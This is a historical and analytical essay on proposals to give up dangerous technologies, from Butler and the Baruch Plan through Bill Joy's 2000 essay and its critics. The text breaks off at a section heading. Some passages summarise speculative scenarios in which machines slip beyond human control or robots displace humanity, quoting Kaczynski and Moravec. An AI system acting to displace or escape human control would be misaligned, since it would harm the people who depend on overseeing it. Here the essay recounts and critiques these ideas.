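# Calls to give up dangerous technologies, from Bill Joy's 2000 essay to the campaign to prohibit superintelligence

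## What giving up a technology means, and the idea before 2000

In debates about dangerous technologies, relinquishment is a decision not to develop a technology, or not to seek the knowledge behind it, because of what it could do. The computer scientist Bill Joy popularized this use of the word in April 2000, when he argued in the magazine *Wired* that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics had become too dangerous to develop freely. Many people who looked forward to those technologies replied that nobody could stop their development and that trying would do harm. By 2023 some people from the same circles were calling for a shutdown of AI development, and since 2025 there have been a public campaign and several bills to prohibit superintelligence, roughly, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

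Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, proposed holding back the technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Governments often restrict products and activities, but they seldom tell scientists what they may try to find out. Joy's model was the United States' unilateral and unconditional decision to stop developing biological weapons.

Regulation is different because it lets the work continue under rules. The US National Institutes of Health, for instance, has guidelines on how laboratories must contain genetically altered organisms, which follow a model that scientists drew up in 1975, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. A pause, or moratorium, stops the work for a time or until stated conditions are met. Biologists observed one on certain gene-splicing experiments from July 1974 until they met to reconsider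 it in February 1975. A prohibition is a legal ban, which may be permanent or end when certain conditions are met. The Soviet Union proposed one in June 1946, in a convention that would have barred every country from possessing, making or using nuclear weapons.

Bans and relinquishment overlap in practice. A ban is one way to make a relinquishment last, but a country can also relinquish a technology without a law. Giving up all of nanotechnology would be broad relinquishment. The inventor Ray Kurzweil came to use the term "fine-grained relinquishment" for giving up only specific dangerous designs while the field continues, and much of the later argument is about whether anyone can separate out those designs.

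### Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics around 1999

Joy grouped his three fields under the initials GNR, though in 1999 they were at very different stages. Genetics was already an industry. The US Department of Agriculture had approved about 50 engineered crops for unlimited release, and biologists had recently cloned a mammal. Robotics, which for Joy included intelligent machines, had produced its first pet robots but little that resembled a mind. Joy wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. He was concerned because he expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of his day, which he thought would be enough for human-level machines.

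The kind of nanotechnology that worried Joy hardly existed. In a 1959 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman had imagined building things at the atomic scale. By 1999, researchers had the beginnings of molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as parts of a circuit, and that summer the physicist Brosl Hasslacher persuaded Joy that it had become practical.

Joy saw self-replication as the link between the fields. A bomb goes off only once, but one thing that copies itself can become many. If a device and all its copies each made a new copy every hour, one device would become about 17 million in a day and about 280 trillion in two. Bacteria already multiply in this way as long as food and space last, and genetic engineers use the cell's own copying machinery. A robot that could build robots could multiply in the same way.

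In nanotechnology, the self-copying device was the replicating assembler, an idea that the engineer K. Eric Drexler had popularized. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) described an assembler as a machine of molecular size that would follow a program to join molecules, piece by piece, into almost any structure. A single assembler would move too little matter to make almost anything useful, so its program would first have it build more assemblers. These could become abundant in days and then build rocket engines, medicines or houses. Nobody had built an assembler by 1999.

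The danger is a replicator that can live outside the laboratory. Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" tough enough to eat almost anything, which would spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. Nanotechnologists nicknamed this the gray goo problem. The replicators need not be gray or gooey; the name was a joke that something able to wipe out life might still be less interesting than crabgrass. The technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* uses the more exact name "global ecophagy" for the conversion of the natural environment into copies of the machine. Drexler pointed out that a single replicator, a speck of ordinary elements, would be enough to cause this destruction, whereas destroying the Earth with nuclear bombs would take masses of hardware and rare isotopes.

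He did not think the accident especially hard to prevent. Engineers could give replicators a counter that stops them after a fixed number of copies, make them depend on a synthetic "vitamin" found only in the laboratory, or store their instructions in several copies so that the replicators could not mutate. Theft and deliberate abuse worried him more, because the safeguards would then face intelligent opponents. He also expected advanced AI systems to out-think whole societies and wrote that people would have to find ways to live with them.

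### Three earlier proposals

The idea of getting rid of machines before they replace us is much older than any of these technologies. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young English settler in New Zealand, wrote a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch under the name Cellarius. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever, in which usefulness to people played the part that natural selection plays among animals. Butler argued that people were creating their own successors by continually adding to the machines' power of self-regulation. He expected humans to become to the machines what horses and dogs are to us, and probably to be better off than before, because the machines would still need people to repair and reproduce them. He nevertheless called for every machine to be destroyed at once, and argued that if this was impossible, human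 servitude had already begun.

Much of this is a joke (Butler pictures a fertile union between two steam engines), and he later put the material into his satire *Erewhon*, according to John Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man*. People might keep their machines because they have lost the power to choose, or because they have thought about it and want to keep them. Butler's reply to the objection treats both cases as bondage, so no evidence could count against it.

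Writers kept voicing the fear of runaway machines in every decade from the 1910s, judging by the references in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. But the proposal that had a government's backing, and that Joy looked back to, concerned a weapon that already existed, the atomic bomb. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946) to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He had taken most of it from a report by a State Department committee and its advisers, among them the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

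Baruch proposed an international authority that would manage or own every dangerous step in atomic energy, beginning with uranium, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Countries could still use atomic energy for harmless purposes under licence. Inspection would be much simpler, because any dangerous plant outside the authority's hands would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also have to stay ahead of everyone else in atomic science to be able to recognise misuse. Once controls and penalties were working, countries would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones they had.

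Joy described the scheme behind the plan as a form of relinquishment by nation-states to an international agency. That is fair, but the knowledge would have survived and even grown, in one place instead of many.

The plan failed over the order of the steps and over who could punish a violator. Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but that one that seized an existing plant might need only 12 months, or less with secret preparation. He therefore demanded swift punishment that no great power could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban first and enforcement measures afterwards, and refused to give up the veto. Smith (1946) reported in a cable that Gromyko's proposal also included destroying existing stocks, which only the United States then had.

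The commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Kihss's dispatch of 30 December 1946 in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*. (The Department of Energy's history, *Negotiating International Control*, dates the vote a day later.) By early 1947 the plan was dead. The Department's historians conclude that Moscow never meant to negotiate seriously, and they cite a Soviet diplomat who told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted freedom from any outside control. They rely mostly on American cables, but the Soviet Union was racing to build its own bomb at the time, which supports their conclusion.

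Biologists in the 1970s had an easier problem, and they handled it themselves. Recombinant DNA techniques let them join genetic material from very different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, and nobody knew whether some combination might cause a new disease. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to pause certain experiments. The meeting to decide what came next was held on 24–27 February 1975 at Asilomar in Pacific Grove, California, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues.

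The participants ended most of the pause. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of containment, to be matched to the estimated risk of the work. The lowest level required lab coats, no eating at the bench and prompt disinfection, while the highest required air locks, negative pressure, showers on the way out and treatment of exhaust air. The participants' most inventive measure was biological containment, which meant using bacteria and carrier DNA too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They thought this could make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. They also listed a few experiments to defer while existing containment was inadequate, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of anything that could make a harmful product.

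Asilomar was mostly regulation, but it included a small, provisional relinquishment. It probably went more smoothly than the Baruch Plan because nobody had to give up a military advantage, and because the people asked to stop were a small profession who could expect to start again soon. They also had an interest in doing so. People still disagree about Asilomar's wider meaning.

### Drexler on stopping a technology

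Drexler had a harder case than either, because the technologies he considered did not exist yet and many countries would want them. In one chapter of *Engines of Creation*, he went through the ways to suppress research in nanotechnology and AI. Joy later drew on the book to describe the danger, and Joy's critics made much the same arguments that Drexler had made against suppression.

Drexler thought personal restraint would fail at once because other researchers would carry on. He thought laws in one country or alliance would be worse, because a movement can stop research only where the people hold power, so its greatest success would give the lead to a more repressive state. He allowed that giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally made some sense, since a bomb cannot occupy territory and a population can still resist an invader. But replicators and AI, he argued, could be used to seize and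 rule a country, or to do without its people, which would make resistance useless.

He found a verifiable worldwide ban more promising but rejected it because the banned work would be hard to define and violations hard to detect. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes, which distinguish work on them from other activities. Biochemistry, however, leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as computing leads to AI, and every step brings medical or economic benefits, so negotiators would have no clear place to draw the line. Inspectors can find reactors, but replicators would be microscopic and AI software intangible, so nobody could be sure that a laboratory somewhere or, eventually, a hacker in a basement was not developing them. Suppression by force would mean conquering nuclear-armed states and then trusting the conqueror to watch the whole world forever and hold back its own research.

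He judged all these strategies doomed but did not dismiss the activists. He wanted "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to postpone threats until defences were ready. The delay mattered because dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than the systems to stop them, much as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. In the time gained, the democracies would keep their lead, confine the free design of new devices to sealed laboratories, and build "active shields", nanomachines that would hunt dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt germs.

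The detection argument is the strongest part of this case, but it depends on the physical form of the technology. It is weaker for technologies that need a large plant, as Drexler granted for reactors. His own plan also has a weak point. He expected the leading power to hold an overwhelming military advantage for a while, and probably to use it to stop rivals from catching up, so that the shields would only have to defend against what someone could build in secret. That is uncomfortably close to the suppression by force that he rejects a chapter later, where he also advises the democracies not to threaten any government's control of its own territory.

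### The forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec

Some of the keenest readers of Drexler's book were transhumanists, people who favour using technology to go beyond the biological limits of the human body and mind. An early group, the extropians, formed around the philosopher Max More. Singularitarians overlapped with the transhumanists but cared most about the arrival of intelligence greater than human, which they expected to transform the world and wanted to help go well. Drexler had described in 1986 how this could happen, writing that AI systems able to build better AI systems would bring an explosion of capability. The computer designer Danny Hillis expressed the mood of the period in a remark that Joy found in Kurzweil's new book. Hillis said he was fond of his body but would take a body of silicon if it let him live to 200.

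Kurzweil, who had invented a reading machine for the blind, predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that technical progress would keep accelerating and that people would merge with their machines and become nearly immortal. He thought humanity had a better than even chance of surviving, which did not reassure Joy.

Hans Moravec, a founder of the robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University, was blunter. In *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* he compared humans to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years once competitors could reach them overland from the north. He argued that robot industries competing for matter, energy and space would drive prices so high that biological people could no longer afford to live. The argument assumes a completely free market, which Moravec admitted does not exist, and robot firms that work for themselves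 rather than for human owners. He thought that taxes on robot labour might support people comfortably for a long while, and that laws might oblige the robots to be "nice", but that the robots would eventually succeed us. Joy picked out the passages that alarmed him, so they show the darker side of Moravec's book.

Joy came to these ideas by accident. In the autumn of 1998, when he was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, he and Kurzweil both spoke at a technology conference. Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument with Searle about whether robots could be conscious. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his unpublished book to read. Joy started showing passages to friends, and about eighteen months later *Wired* printed Joy's essay.

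## Bill Joy's argument of April 2000

On 2 October 1999, when the American Academy of Arts and Sciences admitted him as a member, Joy gave a short talk there on the ethics of new technology, an early version of his *Wired* essay. The Academy could not print the talk at the time because Joy had an agreement with the magazine, according to the editor's note to Joy's *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*. The essay expands the talk and adds memoir, scattering the argument among passages on his grandmother's career as a nurse, Michelangelo, and nights he spent writing software.

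### The passage by Kaczynski

The passage in Kurzweil's book that troubled Joy most was a long quotation whose writer supposes that machines can do everything better than people and considers two cases. In the first, people let the machines make their own decisions. Nobody would hand over power on purpose, but people would accept the machines' decisions because they brought better results, until the systems were too complex for humans to run and switching them off would amount to suicide. In the second, a small elite keeps control of the machines. Because it would no longer need anyone else's labour, it might kill everybody else, persuade them to have fewer children until they died out, or keep them as something like domestic animals, with psychological treatment for the dissatisfied.

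Kurzweil's book reveals only on the next page that the passage's writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. His bombs killed three people over 17 years, and one badly injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy handed the book to friends and watched them discover who had written the passage. He called Kaczynski's acts murderous and criminally insane, and felt that he could easily have been the next target. But he thought that calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not answer his argument, and he admitted to seeing "some merit in the reasoning" of this one passage. He read it as a description of unintended consequences, like the resistant bacteria caused by overusing antibiotics.

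The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* called the essay a landmark but said that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had pounced on its quotation from Kaczynski. Joy hardly needed the quotation, since neither of Kaczynski's two cases involves a manufactured plague or a machine that copies itself. Joy got to his main subject by recalling Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a disease that kills selectively. Joy remarked that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician. The rest of the essay is mostly about accidents and people with a grudge and the right knowledge, and much less about a slow loss of control to machines that people depend on.

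Joy should have given that slow loss more space. When he raised his worries with Danny Hillis over dinner in Los Angeles, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. But Kaczynski's first case is exactly that kind of change, so the answer offers no reassurance about it. Joy reported the answer without discussing it further.

### The steps of the argument

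Joy did not number his steps. In order, they are roughly these:

1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics can all produce things that copy themselves, so a single accident or attack can grow until nobody can stop it.
2. Knowledge alone will be enough to misuse them, because the work will need neither large facilities nor rare raw materials.
3. Companies are developing them for profit, in competition with one another, so the secrecy and state control that surrounded nuclear weapons will not contain them.
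4. People cannot solve the problem by leaving Earth, and defensive shields will either fail or be as dangerous as the threat.
5. The risk of extinction outweighs what people would gain from the knowledge.
6. Therefore "the only realistic alternative" is relinquishment.

Joy's concern about self-replication grew out of his 25 years of work on computer networks. A program that copies itself out of control can at worst disable a machine or a network, but a physical replicator could damage the living world. He also suspected that self-replication might be more fundamental than people thought, and therefore harder or even impossible to control. He cited the biologist Stuart Kauffman's 1996 article in *Nature* about a chain of 32 amino acids that speeds up its own production. The Register thought it was an enormous jump from this molecule to machines that copy themselves.

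John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, made the same objection more generally. Futurists, they wrote, tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", assuming that once someone has taken the first step the others are easy. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) listed three very large steps that Joy had treated this way: from genetic engineering to a plague, from simulations to runaway nanotechnology, and from self-copying peptides to a robot species. The objection is strong for nanotechnology and robotics but weaker for genetics, because microbes already copy themselves. Joy's defence was that the last step need not be large or hard, though it had been for the atomic bomb, and that the breakthrough could be as sudden as the cloning of a mammal. The possibility of a sudden breakthrough is a reason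 to keep watching these technologies, but it does not show that the steps are small.

Joy called the danger in the second step knowledge-enabled mass destruction. Nuclear weapons had required materials that were almost impossible to get and information that governments guarded, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had usually been large. Joy thought the new technologies would give the same power to "extreme individuals". His own career suggests a difficulty with this step. He had spent 20 years trying to make computers reliable, with limited success, and concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things. If professionals often fail to make complicated things work, a lone attacker should fail even more often. The argument still holds if the attacker can simply copy what professionals have already made to work. Joy probably had this in mind, since he wrote that ideas,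 unlike uranium, can be copied freely.

Joy also doubted that anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world. He said so in a telephone interview for Markoff's (2000) report on the essay, which appeared the day the magazine went on sale. If he was right, it is hard to see why relinquishment is the realistic option.

### Dates and odds

Joy thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. Until 1999 he had expected the steady improvement of computer chips, known as Moore's law, to run into physical limits around 2010. Molecular electronics persuaded him that it could continue for another 30 years, producing machines a million times as powerful as those of 2000 (about 20 doublings, or one every 18 months). He thought it was only a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species that makes improved copies of itself.

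Joy's forecast is about hardware. He did not explain how anyone would write the software, and he thought the software of his day clearly could not think. Brown and Duguid were much more dismissive, writing that computer science was about as far as it had ever been from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. After the language models of the 2020s, their judgement looks far worse than it did in 2000, and Joy's date looks better.

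His predictions about nanotechnology were less accurate. After he spoke about its ethics at a conference in 1989, physicists convinced him that it might not work, or at least not soon. Ten years later he expected molecular electronics to become enormously lucrative within the decade. He also thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years", but no assembler had been built by the end of that period.

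Joy relied on other people for the size of the risk. The philosopher John Leslie had concluded in *The End of the World* (1996) that the risk of human extinction was at least 30 percent. Joy did not give the period this covered, so the annual risk is unclear. Thirty percent over one century is about 0.36 percent a year, while over five centuries it is about 0.07 percent. The estimate also does not separate out the risk from the three technologies. In a note, Joy added that Leslie's figure would be substantially higher for anyone who accepts the doomsday argument, which holds that we should hesitate to believe we are among the very earliest of all the humans who will ever live, and so have a reason to expect fewer people after us. Joy noted that this argument only revises an existing estimate and does not produce one.

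Joy himself later put the probability of a "civilization-changing event" most likely in the double digits and perhaps as high as 50 percent, according to the New York Times' *Proceed With Caution* (2004). He was thinking of terrorism but also of a pandemic that might start from an accident or from advanced research, and he pointed out that scientists had recently assembled the polio virus in a laboratory.

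If extinction is as bad as Joy thought, a chance of a few percent would justify large sacrifices, so the argument does not depend on any of these numbers being right. It assumes, however, that giving up the knowledge would lower the risk and that no smaller sacrifice would.

### Whether every defence fails

Joy quickly rejected the alternatives. Some people had suggested spreading into the galaxy with probes that replicate as they go. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, who would be most of us, and whether the survivors would take their problems with them. Another objection, which he did not raise, is that the probes would be self-replicating machines, one of the dangers he was warning about.

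Joy began his argument against shields with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to stop Soviet missiles. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local defences might, at vast expense, let through only a few percent of the missiles, but that a national umbrella was nonsense. Clarke supposed that a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but that its technology would also produce weapons far worse than missiles. Joy then turned to Drexler's active shields, nanomachines that would hunt dangerous replicators. He objected that nothing could prevent such a shield from developing an autoimmune disease and attacking the biosphere. He said only that shields against genetics and robotics would face similar difficulties.

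The comparison with missiles does not carry over well, because a leaky defence can work against a plague but not against warheads. A missile shield that lets 5 percent through has failed, because each warhead can destroy a city. Something that spreads by copying itself dies out if each copy leaves, on average, fewer than one successor. If each case of a disease would otherwise cause three more, preventing just over two thirds of these infections is enough to make the outbreak shrink. Joy needed to show that defence would fail, and he didn't. It still might, because an attacker could design a disease to get round a vaccine, and a replicator that copies itself every hour might spread before anyone responded.

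Joy's worry about autoimmunity is reasonable, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. People are much better off with an immune system, even though it sometimes attacks the body. In *Joy, to the World*, Virginia Postrel, an editor at the libertarian magazine *Reason*, used his own best example against him. She pointed out that the United States gave up biological weapons but kept the Centers for Disease Control and went on vaccinating its soldiers. She wanted as many ways as possible to recover from disasters that nobody could foresee.

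Some evidence also supports Joy. Piller (2000), in *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*, noted that research on biological weapons is almost identical to research on defences against them, more so than for any other type of weapon. A crash programme of defence could therefore spread the knowledge Joy wanted to restrict. The overlap is also a problem for relinquishment, because a country that keeps its vaccine research has given up little of that knowledge.

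Joy's claim was also about time, since he wrote that nobody could build shields "in the time frame of interest". If the problem was time, the natural remedy was to delay the dangerous work until the defences were ready, as Drexler had proposed, which is a much milder step than giving up the knowledge. Joy did not discuss such a delay. He called some of Drexler's safeguards naive without saying which ones or why.

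Ordinary regulation got even less attention. In a note, Joy discussed David Forrest's argument about strict liability, under which developers pay for any harm they cause, whether or not they were careless. No developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere, so in theory nobody should develop nanotechnology under such a rule. That left government regulation, which Joy called "not a comforting thought". He may have been right, but his own proposal required much more government power than most regulation does. The claim that no other remedy is realistic is the least supported step in his argument.

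### How much Joy asked people to give up

Many readers thought Joy wanted whole fields stopped. Postrel summed up his message as a demand to stop technological research. The introduction to Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, describes Joy as advocating that research on self-replicating technologies be relinquished, and Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, took him to mean a voluntary end to investigation and progress in all three areas. Peter Trei, an early reader who worked at RSA Security, sent an alert to a mailing list under the heading *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*. Journalists often described his position more mildly. Salon (2000) said he wanted to slow the race and rein in the technologies.

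Joy proposed limiting the pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge" and verifying the relinquishment of "certain GNR technologies" (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics), rather than giving up these fields entirely. He wrote that verification would be as hard as telling relinquished activities from legitimate ones, which implies that some work in these fields would remain legitimate. He agreed that golden rice, genetically engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. His main concern with genetic engineering was that it gave people the power to make a plague. He did not ask anyone to stop work on molecular electronics, though he saw it as a step towards assemblers. He kept his own job, but wrote that he would be obliged to stop if he came to believe that more reliable software made the world more dangerous.

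Still, the strong reading has some basis. The phrase "the technologies that are too dangerous" could mean all three fields. Joy's examples of acceptable work all come from genetics and electronics, and he gave none for intelligent machines. If it really is a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species, it seems a cautious roboticist could do little beyond building the simple machines of the day. Overall, it seems that Joy asked for something close to fine-grained relinquishment in genetics, did not say where to draw the line in nanotechnology, and came near to asking for broad relinquishment of intelligent machines without saying so.

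### The missing rule

Joy gave no rule for deciding which knowledge to forgo. He came closest when he wrote that if we could agree, as a species, on what we wanted, where we were headed and why, then we might understand what we can and should relinquish. Postrel replied that more than six billion people with their own plans would never agree on that, so his conclusion did not follow. She is right about that, but countries have agreed on bans without agreeing about the purpose of human life. A ban on plague weapons requires only that almost everyone opposes plagues.

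Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, had a different objection, which appears in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. He argued that people cannot say even now whether cars have been good for society on balance, so they cannot judge in advance which technologies to give up. But relinquishment doesn't require a full account of harms and benefits, only a judgement that the worst outcome is bad enough and likely enough. Dertouzos's point also applies to going ahead, since people who can't foresee a technology's effects can't know that it is safe to develop.

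It is hard to get from a judgement about which outcomes are unacceptable to a judgement about which knowledge to give up. A rule against anything that copies itself would rule out golden rice, along with every other engineered crop and microbe. A rule against whatever could cause extinction would cover plagues and free-living replicators, but hardly anyone was openly asking to build those, and a biologist could not use the rule to work out which experiments lead to them. Joy wrote that "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances" leads to great power and great danger, which Drexler had already given as a reason why bans would fail. Joy reread *Engines of Creation* while he was working out his argument, so he should have known this objection, but his essay does not answer it.

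### How Joy meant to enforce it

Joy called the American decision to give up biological weapons a "shining" example of relinquishment. By his account, the United States had realised that the weapons would take enormous effort to invent but would then be easy for rogue states and terrorists to copy, so American research was creating a threat to Americans. This argument supports acting alone if rivals can only copy, because the leader makes itself safer by not inventing, but the leader gains little by stopping if rivals can invent the technology themselves. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, assumed they could when he told a reporter that relinquishment was foolish because other countries might develop the technology. Joy had already argued that this time there was no war and no implacable enemy, and that habit, desire, the economic system and the competitive need to know drove the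 work. He still thought an arms race was perhaps the greatest risk.

Joy wanted inspection of the new technologies like that for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as laboratories. He admitted that nuclear weapons had been easier to control, because military and commercial work were reasonably separate and inspectors could measure radioactivity. Companies would have to show what they were doing, which would threaten their trade secrets, so he suggested new forms of intellectual property protection. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

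He also asked scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if doing so would seriously harm them personally. He was responding to Hans Bethe, a physicist from the wartime bomb project, who had called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. Joy hoped countries could get into the habit of relinquishment by starting with nuclear weapons. He thought cutting the world's stock to 100 would remove the threat of nuclear extinction.

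Critics objected to the inspections. Postrel said they would mean constant surveillance of every garage, basement and bathroom on the planet, and The Register also thought they were not very practical. Piller called the biological weapons treaty "a thin reed" because Iraq and the Soviet Union, among others, had ignored their obligations or helped spread the weapons.

The inspectors, trade-secret rules and whistleblowers in Joy's plan suit large companies, which have sites to visit and employees who may talk, but the person he feared most works alone with no special equipment. The plan makes more sense if it is meant to stop companies and universities from producing the knowledge that such a person would later use. That would also explain why he wanted to limit knowledge, when most arms control limits weapons. But the plan would then have to work nearly everywhere and for a long time, because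 a single publication could undo it.

### The reception, and what Joy proposed later

The press took up the essay quickly. In the five days from 13 March, Joy was on NPR, CNN, CNBC, Fox News, Canada's CBC, *Good Morning America* and *Charlie Rose*, according to *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*. The host of *Good Morning America* repeated a comparison with Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Postrel traced the comparison to Joy and pointed out that Einstein had not advised Roosevelt to renounce the bomb. Joy's standing drew much of the attention. Markoff noted that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, whereas Joy was one of the computer industry's leading engineers.

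Joy's colleagues were mostly unmoved. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's chief technology officer, then on leave, told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology because change frightened them. This is a fair account of the psychology but weak evidence against Joy's warning, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of human extinction. *Valley to Bill Joy* (Chaudhry, 2000) reports that Moravec said people would turn into robots and that this was "both inevitable and desirable". John Koza, who worked on genetic programming, said that researchers had discussed all these issues in the early 1990s. Joy told Chaudhry that he saw fatalism in the industry and that ordinary people seemed to get the point more easily. He also said that truth could not be an ethical goal in itself.

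After the essay appeared, Joy spoke at Harvard on whether humans were an endangered species and warned of "knowledge-based weapons of mass destruction", Castillo reported in *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects*. By October 2000 he was giving talks or publishing follow-up articles at least once a week, by Dixon's count. In early 2001 religious and scientific groups, including a programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, sponsored a forum at Grace Cathedral in San Francisco that took his essay as its starting point, according to a press report copied in *Re: Bill Joy again*. Kurzweil wrote a longer reply to the essay, as did Brown and Duguid.

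By 2004 his proposals were more modest. He wanted businesses doing research that their peers considered risky to have to buy insurance against catastrophes, and he wanted guilds of scientists to be able to restrict access to dangerous ideas, such as the genetic code of plague or flu. The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy in NYT require insurance for risky research* quotes him as saying, "Perhaps there would be secrets." These proposals fit the narrow reading of the essay, and they begin to fill its largest gap, which is who decides what is too dangerous, by leaving that decision to the researchers' peers. But a guild can only restrict access to knowledge that somebody has already discovered. And compulsory insurance could not cover the loss of the biosphere, because, as Joy had pointed out in his own note in 2000, nobody could pay for it.

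## The replies of 2000 to 2005: impossible, harmful, or right only in part

Max More, the philosopher around whom the extropians had formed, answered Joy on 7 May 2000, about eight weeks after the essay went on sale. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he first complained that Joy had attended one Foresight Institute conference, in 1989, but showed no sign of having since followed the work of people who had spent years on these dangers. He then argued that relinquishment was unworkable and "ethically appalling". He mentioned a third objection, that in practice it would bring authoritarian control and still fail, but left it for a separate response.

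The charges that relinquishment cannot work and that it is wrong need different answers. Even an enforceable worldwide ban would deprive people of whatever the technology could have done for them, and proving that this loss was small would not give governments a way to make everyone comply.

### More's case against relinquishment

Like Postrel, More thought it obvious that six billion people would never agree, least of all to give up technologies that promised enormous benefits as well as weapons and defences. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect, so he saw no hope of stopping every company, government and hidden group from working on something less conspicuous. Coercion, he wrote, would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". On authoritarian control, he added only a list of the means that earlier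 opponents of free inquiry had used, such as burning books and putting science under state control.

Max More thought a partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because hostile developers would ignore it and responsible ones would be disarmed. He concluded that open societies should speed up their work, since only people with the most advanced knowledge could defend themselves. That conclusion assumes that new knowledge helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Drexler had expected it to favour attackers at first, and More did not address that argument, although he cited Drexler's safeguards with approval.

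Max More was most worried about nanotechnology and runaway AI, and dismissed genetic engineering as an insignificant danger by comparison. This is strange, because Joy's argument is strongest for genetic engineering. Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that self-replicating biotechnology was the most immediate danger.

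More proposed that people should merge with AI. He compared humanity to a dominant company facing a disruptive product, and recommended the strategy of Microsoft and Cisco, which was to embrace the newcomer and extend it. People would gradually connect computers to their bodies and organisations, and the machines would become part of them instead of a rival species. This strategy works for a company as long as it remains the stronger party, and Joy was asking whether people would remain stronger than the machines.

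The ethical half of the essay begins with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that believing in God is the better bet, because belief requires little sacrifice and may earn an infinite reward, while unbelief risks an infinite loss. According to More, Joy had likewise chosen assumptions that favored his conclusion. More granted that if relinquishment greatly reduced the odds of extinction and required little sacrifice, it would be the rational and moral choice, but he denied that it would do either.

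Relinquishment is worthwhile when the reduction in the chance of extinction, multiplied by the loss if extinction happens, is greater than the benefits given up with the technologies. More's point about disarming the responsible is that relinquishment would raise the chance of extinction, which would make it a mistake however bad extinction would be. His point about cures is that the benefits given up would be huge.

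The comparison with Pascal is only partly fair. If the loss were infinite, the size of the odds would not matter, but More himself granted that extinction is not as bad as eternity in Hell, and Joy relied on an estimated risk of at least 30 percent, which is far from remote. However, Joy never estimated *q*, and More's own estimate, that global relinquishment had practically no chance of success, was also only an opinion.

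More then turned to people already suffering. Implants were restoring hearing and sight, and he expected genetic and nanotechnological treatments to deal with many of the diseases that would otherwise kill billions. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that happens to people one at a time, and said people excuse it as natural only because it has always been with them. He noted that crowds protested against engineered crops but nobody demonstrated for faster research on ageing.

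The phrase "serial extinction" makes delay look like a form of killing. Unlike an extinction, deaths one by one leave successors, so the two are equivalent only for someone who gives no weight to later generations. The comparison does have some force for people now alive, since they die either way. The argument also assumes that the technologies would defeat ageing soon enough that a delay would cause many deaths. Other transhumanists later tried to count those deaths.

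More's last argument rejects Joy's goal, so no evidence about risk could refute it. He found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate", and wrote that even if relinquishment improved our odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value the unfettered search for knowledge and progress. He quoted Nietzsche's Zarathustra, who asks how man shall be overcome while cautious people ask how man may be preserved. A person can reasonably accept worse odds of survival for the sake of knowledge and progress, but people who don't share that preference would run the same risk. More had just argued that six billion people would never agree to Joy's plan, and they would not agree to his either.

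### Kurzweil and the question of level

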